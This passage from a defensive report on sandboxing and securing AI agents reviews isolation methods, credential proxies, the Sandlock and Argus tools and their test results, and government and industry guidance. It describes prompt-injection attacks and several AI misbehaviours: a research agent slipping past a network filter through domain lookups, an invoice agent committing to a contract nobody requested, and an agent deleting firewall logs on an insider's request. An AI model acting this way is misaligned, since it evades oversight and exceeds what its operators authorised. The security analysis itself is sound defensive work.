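A check on a tool call may approve a harmful call, and it has little control over what an approved call then does. If the harness lets an agent run a script, the script can start other programs without the harness checking them. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* gives this as the reason for setting limits in the operating system, which applies them to every program the agent starts, even indirectly. These limits restrict which files, keys, networks and other agents a hijacked agent can reach, whatever the attacker tells it to do.

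### Accounts, containers and virtual machines

The simplest way to separate the agents is to give each one its own user account, so that the operating system protects them from one another as it protects two people sharing a computer.

An operator can also restrict which files an agent may change. NVIDIA wants agents to write only inside their workspace, the folder for the current task, because some files elsewhere run automatically or control where other programs send data. Agents should not be able to change agent settings even inside the workspace, since some settings contain commands that run outside the sandbox. If this rule covered every agent's settings, it would also prevent the attack described earlier, in which one coding agent changes another's settings.

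A container goes further by giving a program its own view of the files, processes and network connections on a machine. An agent in a container normally cannot even refer to a file outside it. But containers on the same machine share a kernel, and a flaw in that kernel can let code in one container take over the machine and all the other containers.

A virtual machine has its own kernel, so code that takes over that kernel must still break through the software running the virtual machine to reach the host computer. *Tide* (2026) reports that hosted agent platforms now run each agent in a microVM, a small virtual machine with few features, because one host serves many customers and a container is too weak a boundary between them.

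Many attacks don't need a kernel flaw, because what the attacker wants is already inside the sandbox. For example, *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) presents a microVM sandbox for coding agents on Macs. The sandbox gives the virtual machine access to the user's current folder so that the agent can work on it, which means a hijacked agent can read, change or delete anything in that folder.

### Limits on network access

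An agent that cannot contact the attacker cannot send them stolen data or give them remote control of the machine, so operators often restrict agents to an allowlist of hosts.

The network restriction has to cover every kind of traffic. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) cites an incident that OpenAI reported in September 2026. A research agent in a training sandbox reached an outside chatbot through domain name lookups, which the network filter did not cover. Ghosh's sandbox runs each job in a microVM with no network card. All traffic passes through a proxy, a program on the host that makes connections for the agent and looks up domain names itself. If the agent requests a server not on the list of allowed servers, the connection waits up to two minutes for a person to approve it.

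Data can still leave through an approved host. Tracekit Box does not assess what the agent sends to such a host, and some ordinary services, such as those that fetch software packages, can pass data on to others. In *Sandlock*, Wang and Zheng (2026) add that an attacker's service may share a network address with a legitimate one. Their sandbox can check the host and path of each web request, but it can read encrypted requests only if the programs inside trust an extra security certificate.

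### Credentials that the agent never holds

Giving each agent its own identity and key avoids the problems with shared keys described earlier, but an attacker who hijacks an agent can still steal any key it holds.

NVIDIA recommends starting a sandbox with few or no credentials and adding only those the task needs, preferably through a broker that issues short-lived tokens on demand. A stolen token then works only until it expires, though an attacker can still do harm with it before then.

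A service outside the sandbox can also use the credential for the agent without revealing it. In Tracekit Box, the real key stays on the host, and the virtual machine contains only a placeholder. When a program in the virtual machine sends GitHub a request with the placeholder in place of the key, a proxy outside the virtual machine checks that the operator has approved the key for that host, substitutes the real key and sends the request. If GitHub's reply contains the key, the proxy removes it. The proxy also blocks the request if the placeholder appears in any other part of the traffic it can read.

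Prasakis uses a similar proxy for the agent's login to its model provider. The one exception is when a user first logs in inside the sandbox. SideKernel then moves the credentials out and deletes the copy.

This makes a key hard to steal but does not prevent its misuse. An agent whose key can publish software can still ask the proxy to send a publishing request, and the service will accept it. If two agents use the same key, hiding it still leaves both with all of its permissions. Using the proxy could help investigators, though, because Tracekit Box keeps a separate signed record for each virtual machine. That record would show which agent used the key even if the service's own log did not.

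Ghosh reports that Tracekit Box passed all 13 of its end-to-end checks, including one in which the proxy inserted a key for the right host and blocked it in the wrong part of a request. Tests with malformed input found nine faults, which Ghosh has fixed. These results show that the mechanism works as designed, but a sustained attack by outsiders would be a harder test.

### Caches, memory and old sandboxes

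Running two agents in strongly isolated sandboxes achieves little if both load the same stored material, so they also need separate caches and memories. A long-running sandbox accumulates credentials, code and temporary files from earlier tasks, so NVIDIA recommends destroying and rebuilding it regularly. Rebuilding removes any injected instructions saved in the sandbox's own files, but not those in a memory stored elsewhere that the agent loads again.

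In the Cline case, the bug-sorting agent already had limited permissions and, according to Cline, ran in a short-lived environment. A stronger sandbox, such as a virtual machine with its own kernel, would not have blocked the route that Khan described, because that route ran through the build cache that the two jobs shared. Separate caches would have blocked it, and Cline no longer uses caches in any job that handles publishing keys. Even if an attacker had used this route, short-lived keys would probably have prevented the February release, because the stolen key would have expired by then. However, the attacker could still have misused a key while the nightly job was running. StepSecurity notes that Cline's earlier releases already used a short-lived identity tied to its automated jobs, whereas the unauthorised release came from an ordinary user account. The safer method did not prevent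 that release because an old permanent key still worked.

### What existing agent software separates

Pirch and colleagues tested isolation in four open-source assistants. OpenClaw aims for broad functionality, IronClaw is a security-focused alternative, and Nanobot is deliberately small. NemoClaw, from NVIDIA, runs OpenClaw inside a sandbox. The researchers tried 16 attacks, either from another person with access to the assistant or from a malicious skill. They restored a clean copy of the virtual machine before each test and monitored the system from the kernel. An attack counted as successful if it reached its goal within three attempts.

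The table shows how many attacks succeeded out of those that applied to each assistant.

| Target of the attack | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How tools run | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Separation between users, skills and memory | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| The host and the agent's own files | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Outgoing messages and web requests | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
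| Logs | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |

NemoClaw's sandbox stopped four of the five attacks on the host, but none of the five on the separation between users, skills and memory. For example, one user could read and change another's data, and one skill could read another's private file. The sandbox surrounds the whole assistant, so it does not separate the users and skills within it. Several agents in one sandbox would be exposed to each other for the same reason.

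These tests used Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model. When the researchers switched to GPT-5.5 without adapting the attacks to it, successful attacks fell from 16 to 5 on OpenClaw but only from 7 to 6 on IronClaw. A more careful model can therefore make up for some missing boundaries, but its operator has to rely on it to refuse every time.

### Sandlock

A developer's agent may run dozens of short commands a minute, and starting a container for each one would cause noticeable delays. Sandlock, released in May 2026, confines such commands with features already in the Linux kernel. It needs no administrator rights or container image.

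The kernel directly enforces any Sandlock rule that is known before a command starts, such as which folders the command may read. When a decision depends on what the command does as it runs, such as which address it tries to contact, the kernel pauses the command and passes the request to a supervisor, a separate program outside the sandbox. The supervisor copies the address, checks the copy against the rules and makes the connection itself using that copy, so the command cannot substitute a different address after the check. Sandlock refuses any request it cannot check safely. It can also set a command's file changes aside until the developer's software decides whether to keep them.

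Sandlock can also divide a task into stages with different permissions. Wang and Zheng designed this with Willison's "lethal trifecta" in mind, the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. A stage that reads untrusted content can run without network access, and a later stage with network access receives only what the earlier one passes to it. The kernel enforces this separation, which designs such as CaMeL assume but do not provide.

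The researchers ran ten checks, such as trying to read a forbidden folder, connect to a host not on the list, or use too much memory. Sandlock enforced the rules in all ten. None of the checks involved a hijacked agent looking for a way round the rules.

A simple command took about 6 milliseconds to run in Sandlock, including about 5 milliseconds of added startup time. In Docker, a common container system, it took about 44 times as long. A database server ran at almost its normal speed in Sandlock and at about 76% of its normal speed in Docker. When Sandlock's supervisor had to handle network messages, a round trip took 55 microseconds instead of 20. The extra 35 microseconds is small compared with a call to a language model, which takes at least a tenth of a second.

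Sandlock shares the host's kernel, so it does not protect against kernel flaws, and Wang and Zheng still recommend a microVM where hostile customers share a machine. It also does not control the content that passes between stages, so a hijacked stage can send false data or an injected instruction to the next one. The division works only if the developer gave each stage the right permissions.

### Argus, a defence in the kernel

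In November 2026, Kashyap and colleagues described Argus, a tool they built to compare an agent's operating system activity with what its user asked for. Argus attaches small monitoring programs to the Linux kernel to follow the agent and every process the agent starts. It does not require changes to the agent's code.

Argus takes the user's request from the keyboard or command line, so text the agent reads later cannot be treated as a request. A language model then lists the files and hosts the request names and what the agent may do with each. Permission to change or delete a file counts only if the user's own words support it. The agent may also change files in its working folder and contact a few approved services, such as a package registry.

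The kernel pauses actions that could do harm elsewhere, including sending data over the network, changing files outside the working folder and deleting files that existed before the session. If the user's request or the operator's rules permit the action, it proceeds. Otherwise a second language model judges whether the action fits the request. If it doesn't, Argus ends only the process that attempted the action, and the agent can try another way. After ten such interventions, Argus stops the agent.

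Argus also tracks sensitive data. When a process reads a saved login, for example, Argus marks the process and then any file it writes or process it passes data to. A marked process can freely contact only the hosts that the user named. Argus can therefore catch an attack that reads a key with one command and uploads it with another.

The researchers tested Argus on 126 attacks and 43 harmless tasks in which an agent ran real commands. They ran each scenario five times and counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded and the share of harmless tasks that caused a false alarm.

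| Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, Argus | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.6% | 38.9% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.1% | 27.8% | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 61.9% | 37.3% | 27.9% |

The attack success rates come from adding up the paper's results for each type of attack, and some differ from its published totals. Most of those totals leave out 15 attacks that tried and failed to shut Argus down, but the total for GPT-5.1 with Argus includes them. With all 126 attacks counted throughout, Argus reduced attack success by an average of 34 percentage points, compared with the published 28.6.

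Argus worked best against attacks with unusual effects on the system, such as running the attacker's commands. It did much worse when the injected text arrived in files, search results or web pages and led to actions that resembled ordinary work. Between 53% and 80% of those attacks still succeeded for every model except Opus 4.7. Kashyap and colleagues explain that legitimate tasks use the same file reads and web requests, so the language model that judges intent has to make the decision.

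Task completion fell by only 0.7 percentage points on average. With GPT-5.1, 45.2% of the same attacks succeeded against CaMeL. CaMeL completed 77.0% of tasks, and Argus completed 98.2%. CaMeL had stopped nearly all attacks in the tests described earlier. Argus's developers ran this comparison, and the agent did everything through a command line, which may suit CaMeL less well than a set of narrowly defined tools.

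Argus follows only one agent and the processes that agent starts. If two agents run separately and communicate through messages or shared files, Argus cannot connect what one does to what the other does next. A hijacked agent is also allowed to write to its working folder, so Argus would not stop it from leaving instructions there for another agent. The researchers suggest that copies of Argus could exchange records about where data came from, but they have not built this.

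### What a boundary cannot decide

Suppose an operator gives the mail assistant its own virtual machine, hides its key behind a proxy and lets it contact only the mail server. An attacker's email gets it to forward private messages to a stranger. The assistant uses a permitted tool, a permitted host and a valid key, so none of these boundaries stops the forwarding. The boundaries still keep the attacker away from the user's other files and from other agents. To stop the forwarding, the operator would need a check that compares the recipient with the user's request.

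Isolation also cannot close the channel agents need to work together, such as the notes the bug-sorting agent leaves for the maintainer agent. The operator could narrow that channel by allowing only a report number and a category from a fixed list. But the maintainer agent would then have to read the public report itself to fix the bug, which would expose it to the original injection.

### Speed, money and convenience

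Stronger isolation usually takes more resources. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026), which describes the sandboxes DeepSeek uses to train agents, reports that microVMs need more memory than containers and start more slowly. Much of the delay can come from preparing the software inside the sandbox. *Readie* (2026) had sandboxes ready in 0.29 to 0.42 seconds by restoring a snapshot with the necessary packages already installed. But the right snapshot is hard to prepare because agents often discover what they need as they work. In 30.8% of the 6,833 sessions the paper analysed, the agent requested new packages after its first turn.

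In *TideSand*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found that the processors and memory for sandboxes made up 16.4% of the total cost of a set of command-line tasks with GPT-6 Sol, 33.5% with GPT-6.1 Sol and 74.2% with GPT-6 Luna. These figures include resources an agent would need even without separation, but they suggest that sandboxes will make up more of the total cost as models get cheaper. A typical sandbox also reserves its full share of the machine while the agent waits for the model. By lending out that idle capacity, TideSand completed 3.8 to 10 times as much work on the same hardware while keeping the sandboxes' performance close to normal.

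The inconvenience to users is harder to measure. Prasakis surveyed 68 users of coding agents and found that 26 ran them in a sandbox, 7 had stopped doing so and 35 had never tried. The 33 who had used a sandbox most often complained about network connections, setting everything up again, and sharing files with the rest of the computer. Of the 35 who had never used one, 21 had never considered it and 9 thought the benefit was not worth the effort. Prasakis recruited through personal and university contacts, and a third of the respondents worked in security, so they may not represent coding-agent users in general.

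## What do security guides tell developers and operators to do?

Since late 2025, government agencies, industry groups and AI companies have published advice on which of these defences to use and which tasks to give an agent. They agree on the general principles but say much less about agents that share files, keys or a machine.

### The main guides

The Top 10 for Agentic Applications (OWASP, 2025) lists the main security risks of AI agents. OWASP, a community that publishes free security guidance, released it in December 2025 with input from more than 100 researchers, companies and others. Resilient Cyber's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, a summary by a member of the list's review board, gives the recommended defences for each risk.

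In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, the list's leaders, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), write that the ten risks "are not theoretical risks" and name an example for six of them. The other four include the two that matter most in a shared environment: insecure communication between agents and failures that spread from one agent to the next. In *Agentic Security*, Sotiropoulos (2026) illustrates those two with general scenarios, such as a defensive agent's false alarm leading others to shut down a network.

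Cyber agencies in all five countries of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) back the May 2026 guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, which is also the most cautious. The agencies want organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and to consider simplifying or dropping a repetitive task before automating it. Five months earlier, David C similarly wrote for the British agency that a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that cannot tolerate the risk of injection that remains after every precaution.

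AI companies assume that organisations will deploy agents widely. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from an industry body of leading AI developers, leaves deployers to weigh security against usefulness. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), written for corporate security chiefs, describes how to give agents more freedom as evidence grows that the limits on them work. These companies have a commercial interest in adoption, though many of their specific recommendations match those of the agencies.

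| Guide | Tool permissions | Agent identity | Shared resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP's list, as summarised by Resilient Cyber | Minimum access, with approval at the level of single actions | Separate identities, with permissions limited to one task and a set time | Separate memory for different users and subjects, and signed messages |
| David C | Powers no greater than those of whoever wrote the content | No advice | No advice |
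| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Approved tools and versions only, with a fresh check at each use | Own keys for every agent, and a register of permitted agents | High-risk agents in separate domains, and controls on handoffs |
| Frontier Model Forum | Minimum access, with limits that the model cannot override | An open problem | A warning that injected text can spread between agents |
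| OpenAI | Separate decisions for separate actions, and tests of tools in combination | A record of the agent, its task and the person behind it | Isolated memory, and limits that protect other programs on the machine |

### Tool permissions

All five guides call for limits that hold even when an attacker has deceived the model. OWASP adds "least agency", which means restricting how much an agent may do on its own as well as what it can reach.

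OpenAI illustrates the difference between permissions and authorisation with an agent that processes invoices. The agent notices that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that it can keep working. The supplier and the amount may both be within the agent's limits, but nobody asked it to commit the company to a contract.

Permissions can also go out of date. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a support agent that checks its authority once, when it starts, and then relies on the stored result. An attacker who compromises a scheduling component can use that result to reach account functions that should require a new check each time, and then move on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. An update may give a read-only connector the ability to write data, so OpenAI recommends blocking the new action until someone has reviewed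 it.

A command on an approved list can still be used unsafely. Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, reports a talk by Ariel Fogel, an OWASP contributor who works for Pillar Security. Fogel said that in some attacks the list had helped the attacker, because the operator had already approved every command the attack needed.

David C suggests a stricter rule, which he takes from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes content from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A mail assistant that had read a stranger's email would lose access to the rest of the mailbox, because the stranger has none. This would stop the forwarding attack, but the assistant could no longer look up an earlier conversation to answer the email.

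The guides are vague about what counts as minimum access. The Frontier Model Forum favours granting permissions for one task and withdrawing them afterwards, but concedes that this works badly for recurring jobs, such as updating a calendar from the inbox every day. The Five Eyes agencies tell organisations to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, without saying where low risk ends. Two careful operators could easily classify the same mail assistant differently, because reading a mailbox changes nothing in it but a leak of its contents can't be undone.

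### Identity and shared resources

Sotiropoulos gives an example of what can go wrong when agents' identities aren't kept separate. A coding assistant holds a powerful key for a company's code repositories. While handing over a task, it passes the key to an orchestrator that should not have it. An attacker then sends the orchestrator a request, and the orchestrator uses the key to make a private repository public.

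Besides giving each agent its own identity, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend keeping a register of permitted agents and having services refuse any agent or key that isn't on it. OpenAI also wants to separate an agent's identity from its permission to do a task. When a user requests a task, the system creates a token that records the user, the running agent and the permitted purpose. The agent's software exchanges this token for short-lived credentials, each limited to a particular resource and action, and keeps long-lived credentials out of the model's prompt. With this design, the coding assistant in Sotiropoulos's example would have had no powerful key to pass on.

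Existing standards make this harder than the agencies' list of best practices implies. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the common login standards assume that software behaves predictably and that a single person or machine has been authenticated. An agent is less predictable and acts partly as itself and partly for its user. Sotiropoulos calls the current models of agent identity and trust "emerging but immature".

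For shared resources, OWASP recommends signing messages between agents and checking content before storing it in memory. A signature shows which agent sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way but, like the verified identity labels described earlier, it can't show that the sender's advice is sound. Checking memory for malicious content can also miss planted false facts, which may not look malicious.

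The guides give the least advice about ordinary files. The Five Eyes agencies ask for "strict boundaries" on handoffs between agents, but they don't explain how an agent that opens another agent's file should decide whether to trust it. Under David C's rule, the privileges of the agent opening the file would drop to those of the least trusted person whose words are in it, provided the system had tracked whose words they were.

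### Two rules about combining powers

Two rules of thumb are meant to simplify such decisions. Both specify which powers operators should keep apart, so that an injection does limited damage even if the model follows it.

In June 2025, Willison warned about the "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and outside communication. An agent that combines them can read an attacker's instructions, collect the data and send it out. Outside communication is easy to overlook, because loading an image from a website or showing the user a link to click can carry data out. One tool may supply all three. GitHub's official MCP server, for example, could read bug reports from strangers, read private code and publish proposed changes where strangers could see them.

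Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on this idea and on a similarly named policy for Google's Chromium browser project. Until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse injections, an agent should have at most two of these properties within a session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

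An agent that needs all three in one session, without restarting from a fresh prompt, should run only if a person approves its actions or the operator has another reliable way to check them. Meta gives three ways to bring a mail assistant within the rule. The operator can let it read only messages from trusted senders, keep it away from real private data, or let it send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

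An agent may also change its combination of capabilities partway through. In Meta's example, the agent first browses the web without access to private data, then permanently loses the ability to communicate externally before it opens internal systems.

Willison's rule concerns data theft, while Meta's also covers harmful changes. An agent that reads strangers' messages and can delete customer records, but cannot communicate externally, has all three of Meta's properties and only two parts of Willison's trifecta.

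Neither rule guarantees safety. Meta describes its rule as a supplement to least privilege, and the rule does not cover misleading answers or mistakes an agent makes without being attacked. According to Poireault, Fogel called both rules "helpful heuristics" and said research had already shown attacks working with only two of the properties present.

### Two agents that obey the rules and share a folder

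A research agent might read public web pages and send requests to any site, but have no access to private data. An accounts agent on the same machine might read the company's financial records and email customers, but never open outside material. Each agent has only two of the three powers, so each may run without approval under either rule. The operator might then give both agents access to a shared folder.

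| Use of the folder | Power gained | Agent with all three powers |
|---|---|---|
| The accounts agent reads the research agent's files | Exposure to untrusted content | Accounts agent |
| The research agent reads the accounts agent's files | Access to private data | Research agent |

Sharing in either direction breaks both rules. Instructions on a web page could end up in a research report and lead the accounts agent to email financial records to a stranger. A hijacked research agent could also send out whatever the accounts agent had saved.

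An operator can catch this by applying the rules to everything that reaches each model. Willison's definition of exposure to untrusted content covers any mechanism by which an attacker's text could become available to the model, which includes a report from another agent. But an operator who reviews the agents one at a time will see only that the accounts agent reads company files. Meta suggests that an agent with properties B and C filter its data by author. A filter that records only the last author would accept the report, because a company agent wrote it. The filter would also have to track which web pages the report drew on.

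Meta's focus on the session causes another difficulty because a new session clears the model's prompt but not the folder. Injected text can remain there, and the experiments on stored injections showed how often such text still takes effect later.

The operator could let files pass only from the research agent to the accounts agent, and remove the accounts agent's email tool and any other route to the outside. Neither agent would then have the whole trifecta. But if the accounts agent can still change a supplier's bank details, it has all three of Meta's properties, and an attacker could redirect a payment without stealing any data. Meta also doesn't say whether saving a note in a shared folder counts as changing state. If it does, an agent that reads both private and untrusted material would need approval even to write a summary there. If it doesn't, the note can carry an injection to the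 next agent.

A safe but strict version of the test would treat all connected agents as one agent with their combined powers. Most useful teams of agents would fail it, so in practice an operator has to look at which way information flows between them.

Cline's bug-sorting job is a real example of this difficulty. An operator who looked only at the agent might reasonably have concluded that it had only properties A and C. The shared build cache connected the agent to the publishing job, but that job had no language model, so a review of agents alone would have missed the connection.

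### Human approval

Human approval is the usual fallback when a task needs all three powers. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners reserve it for actions where a mistake would do serious damage or be hard to reverse, such as resetting a system, sending data out of the network or deleting critical records. They want the designer or operator, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval. An attacker might persuade the agent that none do. They also want any request to delete logs held until a person has reviewed it. In one of their scenarios, an insider asks a software-update agent to clean up the firewall logs too, and the agent does so because its permissions allow it.

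Some harm happens before a person is asked to approve an action. OpenAI points out that if an agent reads confidential records to draft a message, blocking the message does not undo the reading or close other routes by which the data could leave.

The person also needs to see what they are approving. OpenAI recommends showing the proposed effect, the resource it changes and the destination, not just the name of a familiar service. The Cursor dialog described earlier did not meet this standard because it hid the part of the argument that contained the stolen keys. For a payment, the person should see the account number and whether it matches the one on file, since that number may be the only thing an attacker changed.

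The agent's explanation is a poor substitute for these details. In an example from Sotiropoulos, an assistant tells a finance worker that a payment is safe because the assistant has verified the policy requirements. An attacker has corrupted the memory behind that claim, and the worker approves a fraudulent payment. If the dialog displays the actual call, the user does not have to rely on the agent's account of it.

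With several agents, even showing the approver the actual call may not be enough. In the earlier example, someone asked to approve the maintainer agent's software release would see a trusted agent doing its normal job. They would need to know that the idea came from a note by another agent, which had taken it from a public bug report.

Human approval is a weaker safeguard when agents ask for it often, because almost all the requests are harmless. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent makes 50 requests a day and one in 5,000 is harmful. The reviewer would see a harmful request about once every 100 days, and would probably be approving out of habit by then. The Frontier Model Forum warns that people may click through such prompts, which creates "the illusion of oversight". Running agents in parallel makes the problem worse, since one person cannot review every output of a team of agents.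 The forum lists the effect of fatigue as a question for further research, so there is little basis yet for saying how many prompts are too many.

Operators can reduce the number of approval requests by setting limits that need no human decision. For example, a mail assistant that can write freely to known colleagues needs approval only to write to strangers. According to OpenAI, too much friction can also weaken security by pushing users towards tools that nobody supervises.

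Software can also do some of the approving. The Five Eyes agencies suggest that several agents approve actions of moderate risk and that people join them in approving the most serious ones. This helps only if the agents judge independently, since agents that read the same corrupted memory may all approve the same bad action. The agencies also warn that a compromised agent can exploit consensus mechanisms. OpenAI allows models to flag doubtful actions but says models should never be the only protection against an effect that must not happen automatically.

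### Logs and incident response

OpenAI sets out a minimum record for each action: who started the work, which agent did it and for what task, the relevant context and policy, the tool and destination, any approvals or refusals, and what changed as a result. Investigators can use this record to tell attempts blocked by a control from those that succeeded. Prompts and documents in the log may contain private information, so OpenAI recommends removing or shortening sensitive content.

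The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend keeping a unified log of all interactions between agents and preventing the agents from writing to it. They acknowledge that such logs become very large and repetitive. In a July follow-up, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) also suggested live monitoring, alerts for unauthorised behaviour and a way to halt agents.

Stopping an agent does not revoke its access. A token it has already passed to another service may keep working, and revoking a credential may not stop a job that is already running. Responders therefore have to stop the agent, revoke its credentials, and check that both steps worked. The company Cline, for example, deleted the wrong key, and the exposed one stayed valid for another week.

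OpenAI divides incident response into stopping the work, containing the damage, repairing what changed and improving the controls. It recommends practising these steps before giving an agent broad autonomy. During an incident, it recommends withdrawing only the authority necessary to contain the problem, so that useful work can continue.

Shared files complicate the repair stage. The Five Eyes agencies recommend keeping earlier versions so that an operator can return an agent to a known good state. Restoring one agent does not remove what it wrote to a shared folder or memory, and other agents may already have acted on that material. Responders would have to find everything the agent wrote after the injection and every agent that read it, which they can do only if the logs cover reads as well as writes.

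### Who is responsible

The Frontier Model Forum divides responsibility among everyone involved. Model developers should train their models to resist injection and anticipate how others will deploy them. Deployers, who offer agents to users, can provide sandboxes, restrict access and keep logs. Users choose the tasks and grant permissions. The forum also lists the suppliers of tools and harnesses, but that list only describes what they supply, without giving them specific duties. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners are more specific, asking developers and vendors, for instance, to verify outside components and to describe tools in a standard format without persuasive language.

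OpenAI divides responsibility according to where the agent runs. If a provider operates the whole platform, it has to secure the infrastructure and isolate customers from one another, while the customer decides who may use the agent and which data it may access. If the harness runs on the customer's computers, the customer is responsible for the files, credentials and programs there, and the provider is responsible only for the model service. In either case, OpenAI holds whoever deployed the agent responsible for the outcome.

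That seems clear enough for one agent. But suppose a programmer installs a mail assistant from one company and a coding agent from another. The assistant saves a summary of a stranger's email in a project folder, and the coding agent reads the summary as part of its instructions. Both products work as designed, since the assistant is meant to save summaries and the coding agent is meant to follow project files. Perhaps neither supplier has tested the two products together.

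Under OpenAI's division of responsibility, this is the programmer's problem because both agents run on her machine. Only she knows that they share a folder, but she may be the least able to see the danger or investigate it afterwards. Willison notes that suppliers have promptly fixed almost all the data theft flaws that researchers reported in their products, usually by closing the route the data took out. Suppliers can't do that for combinations that users put together.

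A large company is better placed because its security team can follow OpenAI's advice to test tools in combination, but it would still depend on logs from two suppliers, which may differ in format and content. The Five Eyes agencies tell organisations to define legal accountability and ownership of risk in their policies, but a company's policies do not bind its suppliers. OpenAI also recommends naming an accountable owner for every agent. On a shared machine, somebody would also need to own the common folders, keys and memories and decide which agents may write to them.
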